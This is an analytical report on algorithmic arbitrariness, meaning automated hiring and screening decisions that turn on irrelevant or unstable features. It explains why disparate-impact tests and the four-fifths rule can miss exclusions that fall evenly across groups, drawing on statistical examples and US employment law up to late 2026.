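# Algorithmic arbitrariness: exclusion that follows no group, and why disparate-impact tests can miss it

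## What arbitrary exclusion is and how it differs from bias against a group

Algorithmic arbitrariness occurs when an automated decision depends on something irrelevant to its purpose. It matters most where software sorts people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank job applicants, and lenders and complaint departments use similar tools. *The Technological Rejection* (Islam, 2026) gives recruiters a second-hand account of a keyword filter that reportedly rejected a hiring manager from an opening on his own team. That rejection may have been correct, since managers are not always qualified for the jobs they fill. But a keyword filter only compares words, so it rejects an applicant who describes the right experience in other words, just as it rejects one who has no experience.

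That refusal does not depend on sex, race or age. Most audits of automated decisions compare outcomes across demographic groups, as Priest (2026) observes in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. They test for directional bias, a difference in outcomes that consistently favours one group over another. But the people a keyword filter wrongly rejects may be men and women, old and young, in the same proportions as the other applicants. That would be non-directional exclusion, the wrongful refusal of people who do not fall disproportionately into any protected group (a group that discrimination law covers).

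### Three things called arbitrary

People call automated decisions "arbitrary" in three senses, if we set aside the finer distinctions philosophers draw between the unpredictable, the unconstrained and the unreasonable.

One kind of arbitrary exclusion comes from an irrelevant criterion, a feature that has no bearing on the system's purpose but is applied consistently to everyone. If the software cannot read a certain file format and scores every such file zero, every applicant who used that format is excluded, and sending the file again changes nothing. The system follows its rule correctly, but the rule itself is faulty.

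An unstable decision, by contrast, gives different outcomes on the same facts, and no rule that anyone could state in advance separates the people accepted from the people rejected. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It set up ten identical job listings and ten test candidates with the same CV, and sent one candidate to each listing. Scores for these identical applications varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

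The remaining use concerns the choice of model. Developers usually choose from many possible models that perform about equally well. Some differences between these models are deliberate, but others come from something as trivial as the random seed, the number that sets off the random steps in training. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) review the research on such sets of "good models" in *Systemizing Multiplicity*. When models in the set give the same person different predictions, researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Formally, two models h₁ and h₂ differ in accuracy by no more than a small tolerance ε, but h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for a particular applicant x. This can happen even when accuracy is equal. If two models each classify 90 of 100 applicants correctly but misclassify entirely different people, they disagree about 20 applicants, whose outcomes depend on which model the developer happened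 to keep.

An irrelevant criterion and an unstable decision can be hard to tell apart. A system that changes its answer when an applicant rewords a sentence may consistently prefer formal prose, or it may respond to wording in no consistent way. The distinction matters in practice because different tests expose different faults. Running the same file twice will reveal some unstable decisions but never a keyword rule, which returns the same refusal each time. A tester has to change the keyword to find that rule. Finding predictive multiplicity requires training a second model, since a single fixed model may look stable. Priest uses "arbitrariness" more narrowly than this report does, to mean only instability, where a decision changes under rewording, a new order of answer options or a repeat run.

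Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm, or with several that closely resemble each other. Monoculture is distinct from arbitrariness, since a shared algorithm may use only relevant criteria. But while one employer's irrelevant criterion may exclude an applicant from one job, the same criterion in a widely shared product can exclude that applicant from many. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that existing law suits algorithms well, but they use "disparate impact", the legal theory that makes some neutral practices unlawful because of the burden they place on a protected group, only for directional disparities. They leave aside harms that appear as "convergence rather than skew".

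### How a model comes to use irrelevant features

A person can write a bad keyword rule by hand, but in statistical models the irrelevant criterion usually gets in by accident. Developers supply records of past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit them. The procedure can keep any pattern that improves the fit, whether or not it is relevant. Suppose an employer trains a model on 300 past employees, and the four who sent their CVs in an unusual file format all happened to leave within a year. This coincidence is no evidence about the next applicant who uses that format, but a sufficiently flexible model will fit the records better if it marks down anyone who does.

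Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that the model has learned accidental patterns in its training data that do not recur elsewhere. The standard safeguard is to train the model on some of the records and test it on the rest. The pattern of the four leavers will probably not reappear in the test records, so using it will make the model less accurate there.

The safeguard fails when the accidental pattern runs through all the data the developers have. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital 34.2% of the scans were positive, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so knowing where a scan came from helped a great deal in predicting the diagnosis.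 They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the two hospitals' pooled scans by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could tell the two hospitals' scans apart more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new scans from those hospitals but only 0.815 on scans from the third system, in Indiana.

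Hospitals differ in many ways, so that drop alone does not establish the cause. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled training groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the disease was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it affected 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients, the score at the original hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score in Indiana fell to 0.641. Making the irrelevant cue more useful thus made the network look better in tests on familiar data. Zech and colleagues distinguish this from traditional overfitting because their networks did well on held-back scans, though other writers use the word for both.

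The best-known detail of this research is the word PORTABLE, which is printed on some X-rays because a technician took them at the bedside of a patient too sick to travel to the regular machine. In an online article, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech published heatmaps that show which regions of a scan raised or lowered a network's prediction. The network ranked one scan at the 88th percentile for pneumonia risk, which was a fairly good prediction. But the scan's heatmap has positive weight on the word PORTABLE and on the scanner's markers, and a large negative weight on the patch of lung consistent with pneumonia.

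The label may well predict illness and still be irrelevant, because relevance depends on the purpose of the decision. Zech thinks the association with illness would probably hold at other hospitals, since doctors everywhere order bedside scans for very sick patients. But doctors order the scan to find out what is in the lungs, and the label doesn't help with that; they already know that the patient could not leave the bed. A patient with pneumonia who manages to walk to the X-ray room may get a lower score for having walked. An employer's purpose is often harder to define than a radiologist's, so people can honestly disagree about whether a particular feature is relevant. It is also uncertain how heavily the networks relied on the label overall, because the NIH records do not identify the portable scans.

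COVID-19 detectors had the same problem. The 2023 article *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reviews work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who found that the detectors relied on confounding factors instead of pathology, so they appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. In an experiment reported by Physics World, Janizek's team also took pairs of X-rays, one positive and one negative, and swapped the written text between them. The models' performance again depended on the text.

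### The group gap and the flip rate

A tester can check directly whether a feature matters by changing it, leaving the rest of the text alone and seeing whether the output changes. Repeating this over many cases gives a measure of arbitrariness that works quite differently from the usual measure of bias.

Write D(x) = 1 if a system accepts file x and D(x) = 0 if it refuses. The group gap is the difference between the average outcomes of two groups, A and B:

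G = (share of A's files with D = 1) − (share of B's files with D = 1)

The flip rate is the probability that two versions of the same case, x and x′, which differ only in irrelevant ways, get different decisions:

F = P[D(x) ≠ D(x′)]

The relation between the two is easiest to see in a matched test. A tester takes n cases and writes each one twice, once in a style typical of group A (call it aᵢ) and once in a style typical of group B (bᵢ), with the same facts in both. Then:

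G = (1/n) Σ [D(aᵢ) − D(bᵢ)]

F = (1/n) Σ |D(aᵢ) − D(bᵢ)|

The formulas differ only in the absolute-value bars, which remove the sign from each difference. In the first sum, a change from refusal to acceptance counts as +1 and a change from acceptance to refusal counts as −1, so opposite changes cancel. In the second, every change counts as 1. The gap in such a test therefore can't be larger than the flip rate, but it can be much smaller.

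Suppose a system accepts 40 of 100 cases written in style B. When the same cases are rewritten in style A, five that were refused are accepted and five that were accepted are refused, so the total is still 40. The group gap is (5 − 5)/100 = 0, and a check that compares the groups' selection rates, as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice does, finds no disparity. The flip rate is (5 + 5)/100 = 10%, which means that ten people's outcomes depended on their style of writing. Outside a test, none of them would learn this, because a real applicant submits only one version.

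If all ten changes had gone upward, the flip rate would still have been 10%, but the gap would have been ten percentage points, a clear advantage for one style. The flip rate alone can't show whether the changes favour one style or cancel out, and a gap of zero could mean either ten cancelling changes or none. When both versions state the same facts, a flip shows that something else changed the decision, but determining which decision was right requires a separate judgement about merit.

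Priest measured both the average gap between writing styles and the instability of individual decisions in the same three AI systems. It used 1,000 complaints from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Language models instructed to keep every fact rewrote each complaint in 36 styles suggestive of different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, and the three systems then chose a remedy for each version. How often a system awarded money varied by no more than half a percentage point between styles. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites altered a fact despite the instructions, but the disagreement persisted among those that passed an independent check. Priest warns against dividing one figure by the other to decide which harm is worse,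 because they measure different things. The figures do show that a small average gap can coexist with considerable instability in individual decisions.

Exclusion can be both arbitrary and biased, because an irrelevant feature may be more common in one group than in another. Suppose a file-format rule turns away 14 otherwise successful applicants from a pool of 100 men and 100 women. If seven are men and seven are women, the gap between the groups is zero. If two are men and twelve are women, the gap is ten percentage points, though the rule is just as irrelevant and rejects the same number of people. Real features are seldom spread evenly. Bommasani and colleagues mention softball on a résumé as a cue to gender, and Priest notes that vocabulary, grammar and politeness vary with age, education and social position. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate*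 (2026) describes how an algorithm may introduce new discrimination by giving too much weight to unnecessary factors that correlate with identity. Futurism reported a possible example. Chad Markey, a medical student, suspected that Cortex, a screening tool that about 1,500 US residency programmes use, was treating his medically necessary leaves of absence as voluntary and counting them against him. His experiments supported the suspicion but did not prove it. If he was right, the tool applied an irrelevant criterion to everyone, and the burden would have fallen mostly on people who had been ill.

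## What a disparate-impact test measures and what it lets through

The main US legal limit on irrelevant job requirements comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, applies to the consequences of employment practices and not only to the motives behind them.

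In *Griggs*, the Court said Congress wanted to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment" when they "operate invidiously to discriminate" by race or another forbidden classification. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) stresses that second condition. It is an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, and it is hostile to the doctrine that grew out of *Griggs*. The first phrase alone would cover a filter that rejects résumés for their layout, but a filter that burdens every group equally does not meet the second condition, however many people it keeps out.

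### The steps of a claim

Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to set out how a disparate-impact claim works. The applicant must first show that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" on one of the protected grounds. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase, so how strong the justification must be can be disputed. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

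The requirement to name a particular practice comes from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were nonwhite, and most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance did not establish a case, since it could have many innocent causes, and that the workers had to identify the hiring practice responsible. The Court also held that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and that the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification was bad. Congress reversed the rule on justification in 1991, so the employer now has to prove that the practice is job-related.

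Kim and Eisler think disparate-impact doctrine suits algorithms, partly because an automated filter is easier to single out than a manager's general impression of a candidate. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court has already called an AI screening system a "unified policy".

### How large a difference counts

Title VII gives no figure for how large a disparity must be. Employers and federal agencies have taken one from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted jointly in 1978. The text in eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the government's online edition, compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

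impact ratio = (group's selection rate) ÷ (selection rate of the most-selected group)

Under the four-fifths rule, the enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80, but not a higher one, as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

The Guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths threshold. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference might not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has made the minority or female applicants untypical. For example, if an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but the difference is only two people and could easily be due to chance. If the employer selects 225 of 500 men and 185 of 500 women, the ratio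 is 0.82, which clears the threshold, although chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred such pools.

The ratio also changes little when nearly everyone passes. If a tool passes 490 of 500 men and 450 of 500 women, the ratio is 0.92, yet the tool refuses women at five times the rate of men. The four-fifths rule is best used as a rough guide to which cases deserve a closer look.

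Under what the Guidelines call the "bottom line" policy, agencies also do not ordinarily examine the separate stages of a hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. A résumé filter could therefore exclude one group heavily and escape their attention if later interviews restore the balance. Exceptions include requirements, such as minimum height, that courts have found irrelevant to similar jobs. The policy applies only to the agencies, though. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written test that had blocked their promotion, even though the employer's final promotions did not disadvantage Black candidates overall.

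### The same rule in two pools of applicants

Suppose a tool rejects every two-column résumé and passes half of the rest. Groups A and B each have 500 applicants, and layout is unrelated to job performance.

If 20% of the 500 applicants in each group use two columns, the tool rejects those 100 résumés and passes 200 of the remaining 400. Both groups then have a selection rate of 40%, and the impact ratio is 1.00. But across the two groups, the tool has rejected 200 people for their résumé layout, and about 100 of them would otherwise have passed.

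Now keep the tool and change the applicants, so that 10% of group A and 40% of group B use two columns.

| Pool | Group | Refused for layout | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | A | 100 | 200 | 40% | |
| Even | B | 100 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Uneven | A | 50 | 225 | 45% | |
| Uneven | B | 200 | 150 | 30% | 0.67 |

The ratio falls to 0.67, well under the threshold. The rule is as irrelevant as before, and only its correlation with group membership has changed. The uneven pool loses 50 more people to the layout rule, but the ratio would fall even without those extra refusals. If 8% of group A and 32% of group B used two columns, the layout rule would again refuse 200 people, and the ratio would be 0.74.

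A little algebra makes the reason clear. Let u be the share of a group that uses two columns and p the share of other résumés that the tool passes. The group's selection rate is (1 − u)p, so if group A does better:

impact ratio = (1 − u_B)p ÷ (1 − u_A)p = (1 − u_B) ÷ (1 − u_A)

The p cancels, and the formula has no term for how well layout predicts performance. If the same share of each group uses two columns, the ratio is 1.00, whatever that share is. A tool that rejected 90% of each group for layout would get the same ratio as a tool that ignored layout. Unequal shares can pass too. If 10% of group A uses two columns, the ratio falls below 0.80 only when more than 28% of group B does.

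### Why nobody has to justify the even-handed rule

In the uneven pool, a rejected applicant from group B has a promising claim. She can identify the filter and show the disparity, and the employer then has to explain how a column layout relates to the job. She can also propose an obvious alternative, software that reads both layouts.

In the even pool, the same applicant's Title VII claim would fail even if she had an internal email in which the employer admitted that the layout rule was useless. Job-relatedness is the employer's defence to a disparity, so a court examines it only after someone has shown that the requirement burdens one group more than another. If nobody can show that, the employer does not have to justify the requirement, however useless it is.

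The Guidelines "do not require a user to conduct validity studies" of procedures that have no adverse impact. A validity study provides evidence that a selection procedure is related to the job. It may show that scores correlate with later job performance, that the test contains a representative sample of the job's tasks, or that it measures a trait that matters for doing the job well. The Guidelines add that "all users are encouraged" to choose valid procedures, but an employer faces no penalty for choosing otherwise. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has its own copy of the Guidelines, which contains the exemption in the same words (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

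Even an employer that discovers a disparity can avoid a validity study by replacing the procedure with one that removes the disparity. Under the eCFR text, the replacement should be as job-related as possible. But suppose the employer drops its layout rule and instead rejects applicants who use a typeface that is equally common in both groups. The ratio returns to 1.00, so there is no adverse impact and the Guidelines do not call for a study of the typeface rule either.

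Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, describes the law more generously in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She writes that under the Civil Rights Act, there is one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer does have to answer that question once an applicant has shown a disparity. But her description is too broad, because an applicant who cannot show a disparity has no way to make the employer answer.

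The Office of Legal Counsel would object from the opposite side that the exemption for procedures without adverse impact helps employers very little. Employers often cannot know whether a procedure has an adverse impact without studying it, and in the office's view virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group. If so, almost no useless rule would be fully exempt. The objection has some merit, but a small disparity is not enough to prove a case. If each group had 500 people, and 20% of group A and 25% of group B used two columns, the tool would refuse 225 people for their layout. The selection rates would be 40% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.94. Chance could easily account for that difference, so an applicant would struggle to prove anything from it.

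### Statistical fairness criteria

Engineers who audit models often use other comparisons between groups, and most of these have the same limit. The simplest is equal selection rates, or demographic parity. With D = 1 for acceptance, as before:

P(D = 1 | group A) = P(D = 1 | group B)

This is the four-fifths rule with a threshold of 1.00 in place of 0.80, and the even pool satisfies it perfectly.

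Equal error rates look more promising, because they take merit into account. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant is qualified. One version of the criterion requires the tool to refuse qualified people equally often in both groups:

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, group A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, group B)

Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, whatever their group or layout, and the tool makes no mistakes on one-column résumés. In the even pool, each group has 250 qualified applicants, and the tool refuses 50 of them, all for using two columns. The error rate is 20% in both groups, so the tool meets the criterion. It accepts no unqualified applicants from either group, so comparing wrongful acceptances shows no difference either. In the uneven pool, the tool refuses 25 of 250 qualified applicants in group A (10%) and 100 of 250 in group B (40%), so it fails the criterion by a wide margin.

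An auditor who reported the 20% error rate in the even pool would have found the fault. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's hides it. Similarly, in Priest's experiment with consumer complaints, average differences between writing styles were small even though individual decisions were unstable. But to report the error rate, an auditor must know which of the rejected applicants would have done the job well, and employers rarely learn much about people they did not hire.

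An auditor could instead compare applicants who use two-column résumés, whose selection rate is 0%, with everyone else, whose rate is 50%. But only someone who already suspected the layout rule would think to divide applicants this way. The finding also would not support a claim, because Title VII does not protect people based on their choice of layout.

### Disability law and the single applicant

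The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 gives employers almost the same defence as Title VII but does not require the applicant to start with group statistics. It forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability" or a class of such individuals, unless the employer shows that the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A single applicant can therefore make an employer justify a criterion. Chad Markey, the medical student who suspected that a screening tool was counting his medical leave against him, could do this if he was right and his illness qualifies as a disability. He would not have to show that the tool treated other ill applicants worse on average.

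Group averages would be a poor measure here in any case, because disabilities differ so much that a requirement can exclude one disabled applicant completely and make no difference to most others. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973, an older disability law, covers federal agencies, their contractors and organisations that receive federal money. The Guidelines do not apply to duties under that Act, so their four-fifths rule is not the measure of compliance with it.

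Disability law does not prohibit arbitrary criteria in general, because the exclusion has to result from the disability. For example, an employer's tool might reject two applicants because it cannot read the file format their dictation software uses. The applicant who uses the software because she cannot type may have a claim. The other applicant, who just prefers dictating, has no claim, even though the tool rejected him for the same irrelevant reason.

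Federal agencies have a broader duty when they hire their own staff. When the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) revised its hiring regulations in July 2026, it kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. Its announcement does not make that requirement depend on a group disparity. American employment rules therefore do include a general duty of relevance, but this one applies to the government's own hiring and not to private employers.

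### Where disparate-impact liability stands in December 2026

Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain in force, but the federal government has largely stopped using them. McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) reports that Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 sought to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal funds. The Education Department rescinded its rule for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also renounced disparate-impact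 cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The most ambitious step was the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, requested by the EEOC's chair. The office concluded that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it allows liability for unequal effects alone and so pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion's leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

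The office treats disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under this reading, the employer's defence becomes much easier. It has to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related. The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works as well for the employer, taking the alternative's cost into account.

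The opinion leaves employers liable for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". In the uneven pool, a rule against two-column résumés may qualify, but the office also accepts practices that are merely "convenient" for a valid purpose, and an employer could argue that it is convenient to discard files its cheap software cannot read. The applicant's proposed alternative might also fail if better software cost more. In the even pool, the refusals suggest no intent to discriminate against anyone, so the office's reading does not help those applicants, and neither does the older reading, under which effects on a group were enough.

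Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Its influence already extends beyond the EEOC, because OPM cited it when removing references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. Both accounts agree that the opinion is not a court ruling, and Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration could overrule it.

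Private applicants can still sue unless the courts decide otherwise, because the opinion changes neither the statute nor existing precedent, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. Claims under state law also survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The opinion expressly excludes disparate-impact claims about age, which come under a different federal statute. It is uncertain how long private claims will keep their present form. The office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. An employer can now ask a court to read Title VII the same way.

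Federal agencies are withdrawing the Guidelines separately. The U.S. Department of Labor rescinded its regulations for federal contractors effective October 26, 2026, and the law firm Ogletree lists the department's copy of the Guidelines among the parts removed. Ogletree reported in July that the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rescission of its copy in November 2026, effective in January 2027. By late October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On that timetable, the EEOC's copy is still in force in early December. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency has also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with arrest or conviction records.

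Rescinding the Guidelines would not remove an employer's liability, which comes from the statute. Ogletree argues that employers would lose an accepted method of proving that a test was job-related, and that courts may still apply the same principles. Applicants might lose more from a separate EEOC proposal to end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an applicant in the uneven pool would find it much harder to calculate the ratio of 0.67 on which her claim depends.

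## The view that discrimination law needs better evidence, not replacement

Kim and Eisler offer the best defence of disparate-impact law as applied to algorithms. They argue that the existing law works better against algorithms than against the human decision-makers for whom it was designed, and that few people win such cases because missing records leave few with the evidence they need. Many other legal scholars believe that civil rights law cannot keep up with automated decisions and that legislatures must write new law.

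### Why an algorithm is easier to test than a manager

Kim and Eisler's argument rests on three properties of algorithms: consistency, replicability and flatness. Consistency helps with statistical proof. A hiring manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on the time of day, their order or how tired he is, so a pattern in his decisions is hard to separate from noise. An algorithm applies the same criteria and weights to every résumé. An investigator can run it on a large set of applicants, split the results by race and apply an ordinary significance test.

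Because an algorithm is replicable, the investigator can also change something and run it again. This helps plaintiffs name a particular practice, a requirement that defeated the plaintiffs in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011). The Supreme Court held that leaving decisions to thousands of individual managers was not a specific enough practice to unite about 1.5 million claims. An algorithm is a single practice, and the employer has to defend its features and weights instead of a manager's "holistic judgment". The plaintiff can propose an alternative, such as dropping one feature or retraining the model on more representative data, and measure how much the disparity shrinks.

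Kim and Eisler answer the complaint that AI systems are black boxes by pointing to their flatness. A model may have billions of parameters, but it is one process with defined inputs and outputs. A manager's decision, by contrast, mixes stated criteria, unconscious bias, office culture and mood, and nobody can work out what each contributed. The plaintiff does not have to explain the model's inner workings, because the first stage of a claim concerns only results. At the next stage the opacity hurts the employer, who must show that the practice is job-related and will struggle to do so if its own engineers cannot explain the model's choices.

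This is convincing for differences between groups, but Kim and Eisler overstate how consistent the systems are. Privacy International got different scores for identical CVs on the same platform. Kim and Eisler acknowledge some randomness in language models but argue that the outputs come from a fixed distribution, so the overall pattern stays stable. They cite an experiment in which language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent racial and gender disparities. Averaging removes the noise from a comparison between groups, but it doesn't help an applicant who lost an interview because of that noise.

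In *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021), Selmi defends existing law by comparing algorithms with the people they replace. He thinks critics have shown that algorithms can discriminate but have not asked whether they discriminate more than employers, lenders and judges already do. He cites studies in which algorithms did better than judges at bail and sentencing decisions, and one in which online mortgage lenders discriminated less than traditional ones. Kim and Eisler cite the same mortgage research for its finding that Latino and Black borrowers paid roughly 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points more on home loans. Both findings can be true, because a lender can discriminate less than its competitors and still discriminate. Selmi concludes that disparate-impact law is adequate for reviewing algorithms, including opaque ones.

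Some of his evidence about people concerns arbitrariness as much as bias. Unstructured job interviews, he reports, have no predictive value and can make an employer's assessment worse. Asylum judges who had just granted several applications in a row tended to refuse the next one. An applicant's place in the queue has nothing to do with the merits of the claim, and it need not correlate with race or sex. Exclusion that follows no group therefore existed before software. A consistent algorithm would remove this particular fault, but it could also apply an irrelevant criterion of its own to every case.

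### How often an arbitrary criterion burdens a protected group

Defenders of existing law can also argue that a useless criterion rarely burdens every group equally. Layout, vocabulary, file formats and career gaps all vary with age, schooling, health or national origin. Because the law protects several kinds of group, a useless criterion has several chances to burden one of them more than others. When it does, the employer should lose the case, because the employer cannot show that the criterion is related to the job. On this view, disparate-impact law already catches many arbitrary criteria, although indirectly.

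The size of modern applicant pools strengthens the argument. With 500 applicants in each group, the earlier gap between selection rates of 40% and 37.5% could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 in each, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred pools. A vendor whose tool screens applicants for many employers has far more data than any one of them, so even weak correlations with group membership should be detectable.

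But a larger pool leaves the impact ratio at 0.94, so the applicant would still have to show that the difference is practically significant. Testing many groups for a disparity also produces false alarms. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, even when the tool treats every group alike.

The argument fails for purely random errors. Suppose a tool refuses one in ten qualified applicants at random. In a small pool, one group may be refused more often by chance, but as the pool grows, the rate of wrongful refusal approaches 10% in every group. More data will therefore make the tool look fair, even though it would help expose a criterion that tracks a group.

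Even a successful claim protects only some of the people the criterion excluded. In the uneven pool described earlier, the 50 people from group A rejected under the layout rule have no disparate-impact claim, because their group did better overall. They benefit only if the employer responds to group B's claim by dropping the rule.

### Why few applicants sue, and three reforms

Few cases have succeeded, even though on this view the law suits algorithms well. Kim and Eisler attribute this to two gaps in what applicants know. Many do not know that an algorithm processed their application, and those who suspect it cannot tell which program in a series hurt their chances. Applicants also see only their own results, but a claim needs results for whole groups, which the employer or the vendor holds.

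The cases Kim and Eisler list fit this explanation. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a suit over software that automatically rejected applicants because of their age, and Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 over discriminatory advertising. Federal agencies brought both cases, and the federal government has since largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law.

Kim and Eisler therefore propose to change what people can find out while leaving the substance of the law alone. Their most novel reform would extend lawsuits by testers to algorithms. Testers apply for a home or a job only to see how the landlord or employer treats them, and the Supreme Court let one sue under the Fair Housing Act in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Under the proposal, testers could submit synthetic applicants to an algorithm and sue over the results. Kim and Eisler would also require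 employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report outcomes by protected class, much as larger employers already report the make-up of their workforce. Regulators would have the right to audit aggregate results, but not source code.

Some of these reforms would be much more useful than others against non-directional exclusion. Outcome reports and audits by protected class would show nothing wrong if the exclusions fell evenly across groups. Testers could submit the same synthetic applicant with a one-column and a two-column résumé, which would measure the flip rate directly and reveal the layout rule whether or not it burdened any group. That finding alone would not be enough to win a disparate-impact case.

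Kim and Eisler acknowledge that correcting a disparity may require a developer to consider race when redesigning the model, and the Supreme Court increasingly restricts decisions based on race. Dropping a useless criterion, such as a layout rule, avoids this problem because the developer doesn't have to consider anyone's race.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important case so far concerns Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use human-resources software from Workday, and that he was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that some rejections came within hours, and Mobley suspects that no person had read those applications. He sued Workday in federal court in California in February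 2023.

In July 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but the court accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed their traditional work of rejecting applicants to its software. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on algorithms that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

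The US District Court for the Northern District of California made the "unified policy" finding in May 2025, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Mobley wanted to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features on or off and that applicants have different qualifications. Judge Rita Lin replied that the applicants were alike in the way that mattered, because Workday's AI had allegedly scored, sorted, ranked or screened them all. Her reasoning supports Kim and Eisler's point about naming a particular practice. But at this preliminary stage she required only substantial allegations, and she left Workday free to argue later that its AI did not work in a unified way.

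The judge also excluded anyone the software screened only by criteria the employer alone had chosen. In that situation, she wrote, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet the employer operated. An applicant rejected by an employer's own keyword rule would therefore have to sue that employer, and someone with 100 such rejections might need to sue 100 employers.

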